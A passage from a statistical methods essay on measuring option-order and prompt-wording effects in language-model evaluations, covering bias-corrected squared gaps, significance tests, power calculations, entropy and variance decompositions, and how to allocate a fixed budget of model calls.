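Multiplying out both expressions gives p1 + p2 − 2p1p2 for the swap disagreement and p1 + p2 − p1² − p2² for the average repeat disagreement. Subtracting one from the other leaves

p1² + p2² − 2p1p2 = (p1 − p2)².

So the swap disagreement exceeds the average repeat disagreement by the square of the ordering effect. Here the difference is 0.58 − 0.33 = 0.25, which is 0.5².

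A single flip is therefore very weak evidence of an ordering effect. A model that picked x with probability 0.65 in both orders would have no ordering effect, yet it would change its answer after a swap 45.5% of the time. The model in the running example, which has a very large ordering effect, changes its answer 58% of the time. One flip therefore multiplies the odds of that ordering effect, relative to no effect, by only about 1.3. A flip rate over many swaps is informative only when compared with the flip rate over repeats of the same prompt.

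Randomizing the order on every call, as Yagubyan did, mixes the two disagreement rates. Half of the pairs of calls share an order and half don't, so the disagreement in the running example is (0.33 + 0.58)/2 = 0.455. A researcher who stores the order of each call can still separate the two rates afterwards.

Swaps alone can rule out sampling noise as the only cause of disagreement when the true rate of swap disagreement is above 50%. If order has no effect, that rate is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which can't exceed 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) applies this ceiling to a panel of models that compared pairs of responses in both orders and named different winners 55.4% of the time. A rate below 50% is inconclusive, as the paper acknowledges for two of its judges, Llama and Qwen. For instance, if p1 = 0.9 and p2 = 0.7, the ordering effect is 20 points, but swap disagreement is only 34%. Repeat disagreement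 is 30%, and the ordering effect adds the other four points (0.2² = 0.04).

The direction of the flips also helps distinguish an ordering effect from sampling noise, although most flip rates discard it. In the running example, the model picks whatever comes first in both calls with probability p1(1 − p2) = 0.54, and whatever comes second in both calls with probability (1 − p1)p2 = 0.04. The difference is p1 − p2, which would be zero with sampling noise alone, making both kinds of flip equally likely. A researcher with swapped pairs and no repeats can therefore detect an ordering effect by checking whether one kind of flip is systematically more common.

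The comparison between reordered and repeated calls also has to use the same number of calls for each. Suppose a model picks x with probability 0.9 in every order. Two identical calls disagree 18% of the time, but four calls fail to agree unanimously 34% of the time, because there are more chances for an odd answer. Comparing four orders with two repeats would therefore show an apparent ordering effect of 16 points even though order has no effect. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) avoids this by comparing two calls in the same order with two calls in different orders. For two of its three closed models, reordering changed answers about as often as repeating did, and the paper gives no estimate of how much of the flip rate came from order.

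In *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks*, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) sent each question four times unchanged and once in each of four rotations, so both conditions had the same number of calls. They also shuffled the calls so that repeats of one question never ran back to back. Answers changed on 9.2% of cybersecurity questions when the order was fixed and on 37.4% when it was rotated. With four calls per condition, subtracting the two rates no longer gives a squared gap in choice probability, but the comparison is still fair, and it leaves little doubt that order was the main cause of the changes under rotation.

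### Why the observed gap is too large

Researchers observe only the shares of x in each order, q1 and q2, which can differ by chance even when the underlying probabilities, p1 and p2, are equal. Suppose the model is indifferent, choosing x with probability 0.5 in both orders, and the researcher makes ten calls in each. The standard error of the difference is √(0.25/10 + 0.25/10) = 0.22, so chance alone typically produces an apparent ordering effect of about 22 points. A gap of at least 20 points would appear in about half of such studies, and a gap of at least 30 in about a quarter.

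Squaring the gap turns this noise into a consistent bias, since a square can't be negative. With *n* calls in each order, the average of (q1 − q2)² is

(p1 − p2)² + p1(1 − p1)/*n* + p2(1 − p2)/*n*.

The last two terms are the sampling variances of the two shares. To remove them, the researcher has to estimate p(1 − p)/*n* from the data. Plugging in the observed share gives slightly too small a value, because q(1 − q) averages (*n* − 1)/*n* times p(1 − p). Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* fixes that, so the corrected squared gap is

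(q1 − q2)² − q1(1 − q1)/(*n* − 1) − q2(1 − q2)/(*n* − 1).

For observed shares of nine out of ten and four out of ten, the corrected square is 0.25 − 0.09/9 − 0.24/9 = 0.213, which gives a gap of about 0.46 instead of 0.5. The observed shares in this sample happen to equal the true probabilities, so the correction makes the estimate less accurate. Over many samples of ten calls per order, though, the uncorrected square would average 0.283, while the corrected square would average 0.25, the true value.

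Counting pairs of answers gives the same result and shows where the correction comes from. Of the 100 pairs that combine one call from each order, 58 disagree. Of the 45 pairs of different calls with x first, 9 disagree (0.200), and of the 45 with x second, 24 disagree (0.533). The average disagreement within an order is (0.200 + 0.533)/2 = 0.367, and subtracting it from the disagreement between orders gives 0.58 − 0.367 = 0.213. The bias appears only if the researcher effectively also compares each call with itself, because those pairs always agree and make repeats look too consistent.

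The corrected value can be negative. For example, it is −0.056 if the model picks x five times out of ten in both orders. The true squared gap is never below zero, but a researcher who plans to average over many questions should keep the negative values, because changing them to zero would reintroduce the upward bias.

Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the bias from uncorrected estimates. Wang tested this on a set of mathematics problems, using five answers per question from each of two models. Even with 2,000 resampled questions, the uncorrected estimate of the variance of the difference between the models' expected scores was off by about 70%.

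Feng and colleagues tested the correction on prompts that had different labels in their records but identical text, so the true variation between prompts was zero. With two calls per condition, the uncorrected estimate of this variation was 0.0406, and the corrected one was −0.0053. The correction can change a study's conclusions. Qwen3.6 seemed more sensitive to prompt wording than Gemma-3 before correction (0.025 against 0.019) but much less sensitive afterward (0.005 against 0.018), because most of Qwen3.6's apparent sensitivity had been sampling noise.

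Comparisons between temperatures can mislead in the same way. When Feng and colleagues lowered Qwen's temperature from 1 to 0, the uncorrected estimate of wording sensitivity stayed at 0.0546, while the corrected estimate rose from 0.011 to 0.054. The uncorrected estimate didn't change because real sensitivity rose by almost as much as noise fell. These experiments tested wording, but the calculation is the same for order.

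Population geneticists have long used the same arithmetic to measure how much two populations differ. Their version, Hudson's estimator, appears in *Identifying Genetic Signatures of Natural Selection Using Pooled Population Sequencing*. It takes the squared difference in a gene variant's frequency, subtracts q(1 − q)/(*n* − 1) for each population, and divides the result by the chance that two draws, one from each population, differ. *Disagreement in F ST estimators* expresses it as the difference between populations minus the difference within them, divided by the difference between them. With orders in place of populations, the true value in the running example is 0.25/0.58 = 0.43.

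For *K* orders with *n* calls each, the researcher computes the variance of the *K* observed shares and subtracts (*K* − 1)/*K* times the average of *q*(1 − *q*)/(*n* − 1), where *q* is the observed share in each order. Suppose a question has three options and the model picks option x in 15, 14, 11, 10, 8 and 8 out of 20 calls in the six possible orders. The variance of the six shares is 0.0183. Sampling noise accounts for an estimated 0.0101 of it, more than half, which leaves 0.0083 for the ordering effect.

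### Testing for an ordering effect

The corrected gap estimates the size of an effect, while a significance test measures only how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one.

Fisher's exact test suits two orders and small samples. In the running example, 13 of the 20 answers are x. If order has no effect, all 77,520 ways of placing those 13 answers among the 20 calls are equally likely. In 4,440 of them, the x answers are split between the two orders at least as unevenly as nine to four, in either direction. The p-value is 4,440/77,520 = 0.057, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

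A chi-square test on the same data gives a p-value of 0.019. With small samples, Fisher's test gives fewer false alarms than its 5% threshold allows, because only a few splits are possible and no cutoff brings the rate close to 5% without exceeding it. For a model with a probability of 0.5 in both orders and ten calls in each, the false-alarm rate is about 1.3%. The chi-square test relies on a large-sample approximation that is doubtful with ten calls per order. Boschloo's test is a good compromise, since it keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% and is never less powerful than Fisher's. With a few hundred calls per order, the choice of test hardly matters.

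With several orders, one chi-square test can cover them all. The researcher makes a table with a row for each order and a column for each option, works out the count that each cell would have if order made no difference, and adds up

(observed − expected)²/expected

over all the cells. If order has no effect, this sum averages (orders − 1) × (options − 1). For the six orders above, with answers sorted into x and not-x, the sum is 8.9. It would have to exceed 11.1 to be significant at 5%, and the p-value is about 0.11. A share of x that runs from 75% in one order down to 40% in others looks dramatic, but the highest and lowest of six noisy shares will often be far apart. Picking out those two orders and testing only them would give a misleadingly small p-value.

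An interval for the difference is usually more useful than a p-value because it includes the size of the effect. Newcombe's method builds one from the Wilson intervals for the separate orders. If *l*1 and *u*1 are the Wilson limits with x first, and *l*2 and *u*2 the limits with x second, the interval for p1 − p2 runs from

q1 − q2 − √((q1 − *l*1)² + (*u*2 − q2)²)

to

q1 − q2 + √((*u*1 − q1)² + (q2 − *l*2)²).

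For nine out of ten, the Wilson limits are 0.60 and 0.98, and for four out of ten they are 0.17 and 0.69. The interval for the ordering effect runs from 0.08 to 0.75. It excludes zero, but Fisher's test falls short of significance, another sign that this case is borderline. The interval's width matters more, because it shows that ten calls per order are too few to distinguish a modest ordering effect from one that nearly determines the answer. With 900 and 400 out of 1,000, the interval would run from 0.46 to 0.53.

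### How many calls a test needs

A test's power is the chance that it detects an effect of a given size. In the running example, Fisher's test has a power of only 47% with ten calls per order, so it would miss a 50-point ordering effect more than half the time.

To plan for 80% power, start from the standard error of the gap, √([p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)]/*n*), where *n* is the number of calls per order. The observed gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Solving for *n* gives

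*n* = 7.85[p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)]/(p1 − p2)².

| Ordering effect | Choice probabilities | Calls per order for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.525 and 0.475 | about 1,570 |
| 10 points | 0.55 and 0.45 | about 390 |
| 20 points | 0.60 and 0.40 | about 95 |
| 50 points | 0.75 and 0.25 | about 12 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of calls needed to detect it. The formula somewhat underestimates this number for small samples. Fisher's test needs roughly 410, 110 and 20 calls per order for the effects of 10, 20 and 50 points, respectively. In the running example, the formula gives 11 calls per order, but Fisher's test needs about 17.

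This formula divides the same sum of variances by the same squared gap as the crossover formula, but its multiplier is 7.85 instead of 2. Reliable detection therefore takes about four times as many calls per order as it takes for order to become the larger source of error, whatever the size of the effect. With a ten-point effect near 0.5, order becomes the larger source of error after 99 calls, but a study with 100 calls in each order would detect the effect only about 30% of the time. A researcher could run such a pilot, find nothing significant, and then make thousands of calls in a single order, where order would cause far more error than sampling noise.

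### What a non-significant result leaves open

According to *Why and how we should join the shift from significance testing*, around half of published papers across several research fields still treat a p-value above 0.05 as showing no effect. This mistake is especially easy to make in tests of position bias, because researchers often run them hoping they can ignore order.

Even if the model picks x five times out of ten in both orders, we can't rule out an ordering effect of 35 percentage points in either direction. The p-value is 1, but Newcombe's interval for the difference between orders runs from −0.37 to 0.37.

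Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, recommends equivalence tests and intervals for showing that an effect is too small to matter. The researcher decides beforehand which effects would be negligible, say anything under ten points, and then checks whether a 90% interval for the gap lies entirely between −0.10 and 0.10. (A 90% interval corresponds to two one-sided tests at 5%, one for each limit.) If the true probability is 0.5 in both orders, a ten-point limit takes about 430 calls per order for an 80% chance of success, and a five-point limit takes about 1,700. Showing that an ordering effect is smaller than a given limit takes at least as many calls as detecting an effect of that size.

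Halsey also suggests Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. One hypothesis could be that both orders share a single unknown probability, and the other that each order has its own, with all values equally likely beforehand. Five out of ten in both orders then favours the shared probability by only 2 to 1. Nine out of ten in one order and four out of ten in the other favours separate probabilities by about 6 to 1. These ratios depend on the crude prior assumed here, but they are a reasonable guide to how little 20 calls can establish.

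A non-significant result can also come from using the wrong test. *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing*, documentation for the pairwiseLLM software package, which compares writing samples, warns that the package's older p-values treat all answers as independent and that a large p-value isn't evidence that bias is absent. For example, in the archived results for one prompt template, GPT-5.1 without reasoning compared 190 pairs of samples in both orders and picked the sample in first position in 47.4% of the 380 answers. The older test compared this with 50% and gave a p-value of 0.33.

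But GPT-5.1 named the same winner in both orders for 176 of the pairs. Each of these pairs adds one choice of each position, which pulls the overall share toward 50%. Only the other 14 pairs can reveal a bias. The published totals imply that the model picked the second position both times in 12 of them and the first position both times in only 2. If sampling noise were the only cause, both kinds of flip would be equally likely, and the probability of a split at least this uneven (the p-value) would be 0.013. The newer version of pairwiseLLM uses this paired comparison. The p-value of 0.33 was no reason to dismiss position bias, but 0.013 is only moderate evidence for it because the table covers 15 model settings for that template.

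The paired comparison can also miss ordering effects. If the model favors the first position on some pairs and the second on others, the two kinds of flip can cancel out. Detecting this requires repeated calls on the same pair, to compare how often the choice changes when the order is swapped with how often it changes when the order stays the same.

### More than two options

With three or more options, an answer is a label, not a number, so its variance is undefined unless the researcher scores one option at a time as chosen or not chosen. But a researcher who scores only one option can miss an ordering effect. Suppose the model picks x, y and z with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in one order and 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 in another. Someone who tracked only z would conclude that order makes no difference.

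The disagreement identity extends to this case. Swap disagreement minus average repeat disagreement now equals half the sum of the squared differences over all options, here (0.25 + 0.25 + 0)/2 = 0.25. With two options, the differences are equal in size, so the formula reduces to (p1 − p2)². Feng and colleagues use the general form for verdicts that can also be ties or invalid replies.

Many researchers use entropy instead. The entropy of a set of probabilities measures, in bits, how uncertain the answer is:

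H = −Σ<sub>j</sub> *p*<sub>j</sub> log₂ *p*<sub>j</sub>.

It is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 bit when two options are equally likely. For entropy, the counterpart of the law of total variance is

total entropy = average within-order entropy + mutual information between order and answer.

The total entropy comes from the choice probabilities averaged over the orders, and the mutual information is how much uncertainty about the answer disappears once the order is known. In the running example, the order-balanced probability of 0.65 has an entropy of 0.934 bits. The entropies for 0.9 and 0.4 are 0.469 and 0.971, with an average of 0.720. The mutual information is the remaining 0.214 bits:

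0.934 = 0.720 + 0.214.

In the three-option example, the total is 1.369 bits, the average within each order is 1.157, and the mutual information is 0.212.

Researchers have applied the same decomposition to other sources of variation. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes its standard use, which separates uncertainty about the right settings for a neural network from uncertainty that remains when they are known. *Uncertainty Quantification and Decomposition for LLM-based Recommendation* (2025) replaces the settings with prompts, so the mutual information is zero if every prompt leads to the same distribution of recommendations. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) measures a model's sensitivity to phrasing by dividing the uncertainty that comes from paraphrasing a question by the total uncertainty. The same ratio for order in the running example is 0.214/0.934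 = 0.23, slightly below the intraclass correlation of 0.27 because entropy and variance weight probabilities differently.

Entropy estimates from small samples need a correction as well. When order has no effect, the estimated mutual information is still positive on average, by roughly

(orders − 1)(options − 1)/(2*N* ln 2) bits,

where *N* is the total number of calls. For two orders, two options and 20 calls this is 0.036 bits, which is small next to 0.214. For six orders, three options and 60 calls it is 0.12 bits, enough to look like a substantial ordering effect. Unlike the correction for squared gaps, this one is only approximate, which is a reason to prefer disagreement rates when calls are few.

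The estimated mutual information can also be used to test significance. Multiplied by 2*N* ln 2, it behaves approximately like the chi-square sum, so the same thresholds apply. For nine out of ten against four out of ten, the result is 5.9, close to the 5.5 from the chi-square test.

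## What changes when the estimate covers many questions?

Most studies ask a model hundreds or thousands of questions and report an average, such as how often it prefers the more cautious of two replies. Each question has its own choice probabilities and ordering effect. Averaging over questions removes some ordering effects, but others don't shrink no matter how many questions the study includes.

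### Splitting an answer into parts

Suppose a study has four items, and x is the more cautious reply in each. The average is meaningful only if x means the same thing in every item. Item 1 is the running example, and all four items are invented.

| Item | x first | x second | Order-balanced probability | Ordering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
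| 3 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

With answers scored 1 for x and 0 for y as before, the answer to item *i* in order *o* on repeat *r* is a sum:

*A*<sub>ior</sub> = μ + *a*<sub>i</sub> + *b*<sub>o</sub> + *c*<sub>io</sub> + *e*<sub>ior</sub>.

The overall average, μ, is 0.55. The item effect, *a*<sub>i</sub>, is an item's order-balanced probability minus that average, so for item 1 it is 0.65 − 0.55 = 0.10. The order effect, *b*<sub>o</sub>, is common to all items. It is +0.10 with x first and −0.10 with x second, because the column averages are 0.65 and 0.45.

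The interaction, *c*<sub>io</sub>, is the effect specific to one item in one order. For item 1 with x first, it is 0.90 − 0.55 − 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.15, so listing x first helps x more on this item than on the average item. For item 3 with x first, it is −0.20, which outweighs the shared order effect, so the model chooses x more often when x comes second. The last term, *e*<sub>ior</sub>, is sampling noise, the difference between a single answer of 0 or 1 and the underlying choice probability.

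The same equation works for wordings or labels in place of orders, with a column for each condition. By the law of total variance, the variances of the parts add up to the total, 0.55 × 0.45:

| Source | Variance of a single answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between items | 0.0163 | 6.6% |
| Order effect shared by all items | 0.0100 | 4.0% |
| Item-by-order interaction | 0.0163 | 6.6% |
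| Sampling noise | 0.2050 | 82.8% |
| Total | 0.2475 | 100% |

### Which ordering effects cancel

A researcher who lists x first on every item will get an average near 0.65 instead of 0.55. The shared effect accounts for the whole error of 0.10. It is by definition the average order effect across the four items, so the interactions add up to zero. If the four items were a sample from a larger pool, their interactions would cancel only roughly. Adding items would shrink the leftover error but leave the shared effect at 0.10.

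For claims about individual items, the interactions become more important than the shared effect. The shared effect raises every item by the same amount, so it can't change their ranking, but the interactions can. With x first, the items rank 1, 2, 4, 3 by how often the model picks x, and with x second they rank 2, 3, 1, 4.

Varying x's position across items cancels the shared effect too. If x comes first on a random half of the items, the effect pushes half the probabilities up and the other half down.

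*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) reports both shared and item-specific ordering effects in a version of Qwen3.8-27B with extra safety training. Han tested the model on KoBBQ, a Korean benchmark of questions about social groups. Some questions give too little context to answer, so the correct choice is "unknown". Han ran 1,402 of these at temperature 0, each in three rotations, so that "unknown" appeared once in every position.

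Using one fixed rotation instead of all three changed the overall rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 percentage points, but 7.8% of the items (about 1 in 13) switched between "unknown" and another answer when only the position of the options changed. An ordering effect that barely changes the average can therefore still affect someone who relies on the model's answer to a particular question.

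Across questions, the model also chose "unknown" less often when that option came first (92.6%) than when it came second (95.4%) or third (95.2%). If every switch had followed this pattern, switches on 2.8% of items would have been enough to produce the 2.8-point gap between first and second position. The remaining 5% or so of items that switched must have done so in directions that offset each other.

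The error was as small as 0.21 points only because "unknown" was in different positions on different items. Han's test setup rotates the options according to each item's identifier. If "unknown" had been first on every item, the rate would have been 1.8 points below the average over the three positions.

Han then drew ten random sets of rotations for the full set of 8,139 such items. The rate of "unknown" answers ranged from 92.60% to 93.16%, with a standard deviation of 0.17 points. If 7.8% of these items are also sensitive to position, independent switches would produce a standard deviation of about 0.15 points, so the item-specific effects seem to cancel about as much as independent effects would. Even so, the model reached the 93% pass mark Han had set in advance with two of the ten sets and missed it with the other eight.

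### Estimating the parts from data

In a real study, the researcher doesn't know the choice probabilities, only the model's answers, and must estimate the variances from them. The variance of the observed item averages would be too high an estimate because sampling noise spreads the averages out, just as it inflates the squared gap between two orders.

A mixed-effects model estimates all the parts together and accounts for this noise. A fixed effect is a quantity the researcher wants to know, such as the difference between two orders. A random effect treats the items, or the wordings, as draws from a larger population and estimates how much that population varies. With two options, order is a fixed effect because there are only two possible orders. Items are usually random effects, and so is the item-by-order interaction, because a new item would bring a new ordering effect. NIST fitted mixed-effects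 models to the scores of 22 language models on three benchmarks, which also gave estimates of each question's difficulty.

Mistaking a random effect for a fixed one makes results look more general than they are. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) compares this mistake to the "fixed-effect fallacy" in experimental psychology. A researcher who treats a single answer as typical of its prompt will attribute some of the sampling noise to the prompt.

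To avoid this, Haase and colleagues collected 100 responses for every combination of 12 models and 10 prompts, all asking for uses of a plastic bottle. They scored each response for the originality of its ideas and for their number:

| Source | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 41% | 51% |
| Choice of prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Repeats of one prompt on one model | 11% | 34% |

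Most of the remainder is interaction between model and prompt. In the same responses, the prompt's share is nine times as large for originality as for the number of ideas, so how much prompts matter depends on what is measured. It also depends on which prompts are used. Five of the ten used deliberate strategies, such as assigning the model a creative persona, while four made minor changes, one of which was to reorder the information. A study limited to the minor changes would presumably have found a smaller share for the prompt.

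Psychologists have long used such variance estimates to design better tests, a method called generalizability theory. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* applies it to AI. A G-study estimates the variances, and a decision study, or D-study, then uses them to predict how precise other designs would be. The main measure is the generalizability coefficient, the share of the variance in scores that comes from the differences the researcher wants to measure.

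Suppose the aim is to find out which items make the model most cautious. The variance of interest is the variance between items, 0.0163. If a researcher makes 100 calls per item, all in one order, the scores also contain the interaction, 0.0163, and noise of 0.205/100 = 0.0021. The coefficient is

0.0163/(0.0163 + 0.0163 + 0.0021) = 0.47.

With 50 calls in each order, the interaction drops out and the coefficient rises to 0.89, at the same cost.

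With only one call per item in each order, no analysis can separate the interaction from sampling noise, because both appear as leftover variation in the same answers. Stanford AIMS Lab also warns that reliability analysis does not detect systematic bias, such as a judge's preference for one position. The coefficient of 0.47 does not reflect the shared order effect, which raises or lowers every item equally. A study that always lists x first can therefore have excellent reliability even if its estimate is off by 10 points.

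### Why the largest share is often not the largest error

Sampling noise makes up 83% of the variance in the invented example, which might suggest that more repeats are the best way to improve the estimate. But that share describes a single answer. In an average, each part of the variance shrinks at its own rate. If a researcher lists x first throughout and calls the model once per item, for *N* items from a large pool like these four, the expected squared error of the average is

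0.0100 + (0.0163 + 0.0163)/*N* + 0.2050/*N*.

| Items | Share of squared error from noise | Share from the shared order effect | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 4% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 61% | 30% | 0.18 |
| 100 | 17% | 81% | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 98% | 0.10 |

With 1,000 items, the smallest source of variance in a single answer causes nearly all the error in the average. The crossover calculation is the same as for a single question, except that each new item also adds a new draw of sampling noise.

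Real data can look very similar. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied choices with no right answer, between two numbers, two baby names or two fictional cities. For each category they made 200 pairs and asked about each pair in both orders with each of 50 wordings, such as "Which of these two names would you champion?" That makes 20,000 calls per model and category, mostly at temperature 1.

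They then fitted a mixed model with random effects for wording and for pair. Across 14 combinations of model and category, wording accounted for about 1% to 20% of the variance, the pair for 3% to 42%, and residual noise for 51% to 92%. On these figures alone, wording seems to matter little.

When Claude Haiku 4.5 chooses between numbers, wording accounts for 19.5% of the variance and noise for 70.5%. By the same crossover calculation, wording becomes the larger source of error once there are more than 70.5/19.5 = 3.6 observations with one wording. For a study with one wording and 200 pairs, the published variances (0.010 for wording and 0.036 for noise) imply a typical error of 10 percentage points from wording and 1.3 points from noise. Even with all 50 wordings, wording would contribute more error to the average (1.4 points) than noise would (about 0.2), if the target is an average over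 all wordings of this type.

Gemini 3 Flash choosing between cities is at the other extreme, with wording having a share of only 1.3%. Even there, the effect of wording would exceed noise after about 55 observations. Estimates this small are uncertain, though. In two of the 14 combinations, both involving Gemini 3 Flash, the differences between wordings were not significantly larger than noise alone would produce.

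### Why more items can make an interval worse

The usual error bar for an average over items gets narrower as the number of items grows. If the study has used one order throughout, the interval narrows around the wrong value. In the invented example, it closes in on 0.65 while the order-balanced average is 0.55. With one call per item, a nominal 95% interval would contain 0.55 roughly this often:

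| Items | 95% margin | Intervals that contain 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±0.19 | 82% |
| 50 | ±0.13 | 68% |
| 100 | ±0.09 | 45% |
| 400 | ±0.05 | 1% |

The shared effect here is large, a gap of 20 points between the orders. A gap of 2 points would do little harm in a study with 100 items, but with 2,000 items it would reduce the coverage to about 85%.

Messing calls his remedy "total evaluation error". The model has the same form as the equation above, with terms for items, prompt wordings, the models that judge the responses, their interactions, and repeats. With *N* items, *V* wordings, *J* judges and *R* repeats, the main terms in the variance of the average are

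σ²<sub>item</sub>/*N* + σ²<sub>wording</sub>/*V* + σ²<sub>judge</sub>/*J* + σ²<sub>item×judge</sub>/(*NJ*) + σ²<sub>noise</sub>/(*NVJR*).

More items reduce only the terms with *N* underneath. The wording and judge terms set a floor that the usual interval ignores.

Messing tested this on 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' responses. Three judges scored each match with each of five wordings, and the target was the average over all 15 combinations. Intervals from a single judge and wording had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but only 78% with 2,000. His own intervals stayed at or above 95%, partly because they also allow for judges and wordings outside the study, which makes them wider than this target requires. The single-judge intervals left out error from the choice of judge and wording, but leaving out error from a fixed order has the same effect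 on coverage.

The prompt terms were small in another dataset, in which three judges rated 141 responses as safe or unsafe under five wordings, three temperatures and eight repeats. Wording and temperature each accounted for less than 5% of the variance. The interaction between item and judge accounted for the largest share, 44%, because the judges rated similar proportions of responses unsafe but disagreed about which ones. Noise between repeats was large for a single item but contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the average.

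These percentages depend on the scale of the analysis. Messing modelled the probability of a "safe" rating directly. When he modelled the log-odds instead, as many mixed models for yes/no answers do, the 44% became 87%. The ranking of the sources stayed much the same, but shares from different studies are comparable only if the studies used the same scale.

On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, prompt terms accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score, based on four wordings. Messing left out a fifth wording that didn't include the instruction to answer with a letter, because many of the responses to it ran too long and were incomplete. If he had kept it and scored those responses as wrong, the prompt share would have been 70%. Leaving it out was reasonable, but a share that can move from 3% to 70% with one prompt depends as much on the choice of prompts as on the model.

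Messing's prompt variants keep the inserted content the same, presumably including the order of the options, so a small prompt share is not evidence that option order hardly matters. He cites earlier work in which minor changes to answer order moved models by up to eight places in an MMLU ranking.

### When a study has no term for order

Many analyses divide the variance into fewer parts, which changes where the ordering effects are counted. Wang divides it into prediction noise, which is the variation between answers to the same question, and data noise, which is the variation from drawing one sample of questions instead of another.

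Separating data noise from prediction noise is useful for comparing models. Similar models tend to do worse on the same questions, so much of the data noise cancels when both answer the same set, and most of what remains is usually prediction noise. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. Repeating each question is therefore worthwhile in such comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between two unpaired scores must be about 11 points to be significant, but 2 to 4 points are enough when the questions are paired and the scores are averaged over repeats.

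Wang also criticises error bars based only on reruns of the same questions, because they leave out data noise. Messing reanalysed one such leaderboard, Terminal-Bench 2.0, which covers computer tasks. Its published intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but none after he added the variation between tasks and between the software setups that run the models.

In Wang's scheme, order has no term of its own, and where its effects go depends on how the researcher sets the order. For the four invented items, the two parts would be:

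| Order of the options | Variance between items | Variance between repeats |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every item | 0.0325 | 0.2050 |
| Random for each item, then kept for all repeats | 0.0425 | 0.2050 |
| Random for every call | 0.0163 | 0.2313 |

The first row is the average of the results for x first and x second. All the ordering effects look like prediction noise when the order is random for every call, and like differences between items when each item keeps one random order. In the first row, the interaction still counts as a difference between items, but the shared effect is in neither column. It has moved the average itself, so no breakdown of the variance around that average can detect it. This is also the only design in which the shared effect biases the result.

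Comparing two models in the same order removes the ordering effect only if it is equal in both models, and it often isn't. In the data from Blumer and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first-listed baby name 82% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 52%. Every pair appeared in both orders, so if a model chooses the first-listed option in a share *f* of the comparisons, the average of p1 − p2 is 2*f* − 1. The average ordering effect is therefore 64 points for Claude Haiku and 4 for Gemini. GPT-5 Mini chose the first-listed city only 39% of the time, an effect of 22 points in favour of the second.

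The effect of order also depends on wording. Prompts phrased as commands tended to strengthen the preference for the first option, while prompts with an inserted phrase sometimes shifted it toward the second. Accounting for this wording-by-order interaction would require another term.

The mixed model that produced the shares for wording and noise has no order term. If it were fitted to single answers, it would count ordering effects as noise, because neither the wording nor the pair can account for them. In the invented example, a model with only an item term would give a noise share of 93%, when the true share is 83%.

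But the published variances seem too small for single answers. Yes/no answers that split evenly have a variance of 0.25, while the totals here are between about 0.04 and 0.07. For Claude Haiku and names, the shared order effect alone would add 0.32² = 0.10 to the variance of single answers, which is more than the published total of 0.061. Blumer and colleagues may have averaged the two orders before fitting the model. If so, the ordering effects had already cancelled, and we can learn almost nothing about their size from the noise share.

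The residual includes both sampling noise and any tendency of a particular wording to favour a particular pair, because each pair appeared only once per wording and order. Separating the two would take repeated calls with the same pair, wording and order. Adding order to the model wouldn't need more calls, because the 20,000 answers already include every pair 50 times in each order.

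## How should a fixed number of calls be divided?

A researcher with a fixed number of calls must divide them among repeats, different orders and wordings, and more items. Blumer and colleagues spread their 20,000 calls per model and category over pairs, wordings and orders, and never repeated a prompt. That is close to the best possible use of the calls for estimating an average, but repeats are worth making for other purposes, such as measuring noise or picking a winner.

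### One call in each of many conditions

Suppose a researcher draws *k* conditions at random from a large pool of reasonable wordings and orders, makes *n* calls in each, and averages all the answers. The variance of that average is

between/*k* + within/(*kn*),

where "between" and "within" are the between-condition and within-condition variances. With a fixed total of *T* = *kn* calls, this becomes

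(*n* × between + within)/*T*.

Sampling noise contributes within/*T* however the researcher divides the calls, but the error from the choice of conditions grows with *n*. So if every call costs the same, it is best to make one call in each of many conditions. The next table uses a pool of conditions that vary as much as the two orders in the running example, with a between-condition variance of 0.0625 and a within-condition variance of 0.165.

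| Conditions | Calls in each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.253 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.089 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.054 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.048 |

Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, prove the same result for a different average. They compare two models by averaging the squared difference between the log-probabilities the models give to the same responses, over many prompts. For a fixed number of responses, one response per prompt gives the lowest variance as long as the prompts differ at all. The proof assumes that new prompts are independent and that using a new prompt takes no more resources than reusing an old one.

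*GYROval* reviews a study by Žatuchin in which increasing the number of repeats from 1 to 20 also made little difference, raising the generalizability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

Measuring sampling noise takes at least two calls in some conditions, because one call per condition can't separate chance variation from differences between the conditions. In the table, using two calls in every condition raises the standard error from 0.048 to 0.054, and the increase cannot exceed 41%. This loss of precision is modest for a pilot, especially since the pilot's answers can count toward the final estimate.

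### 100 calls on the running example

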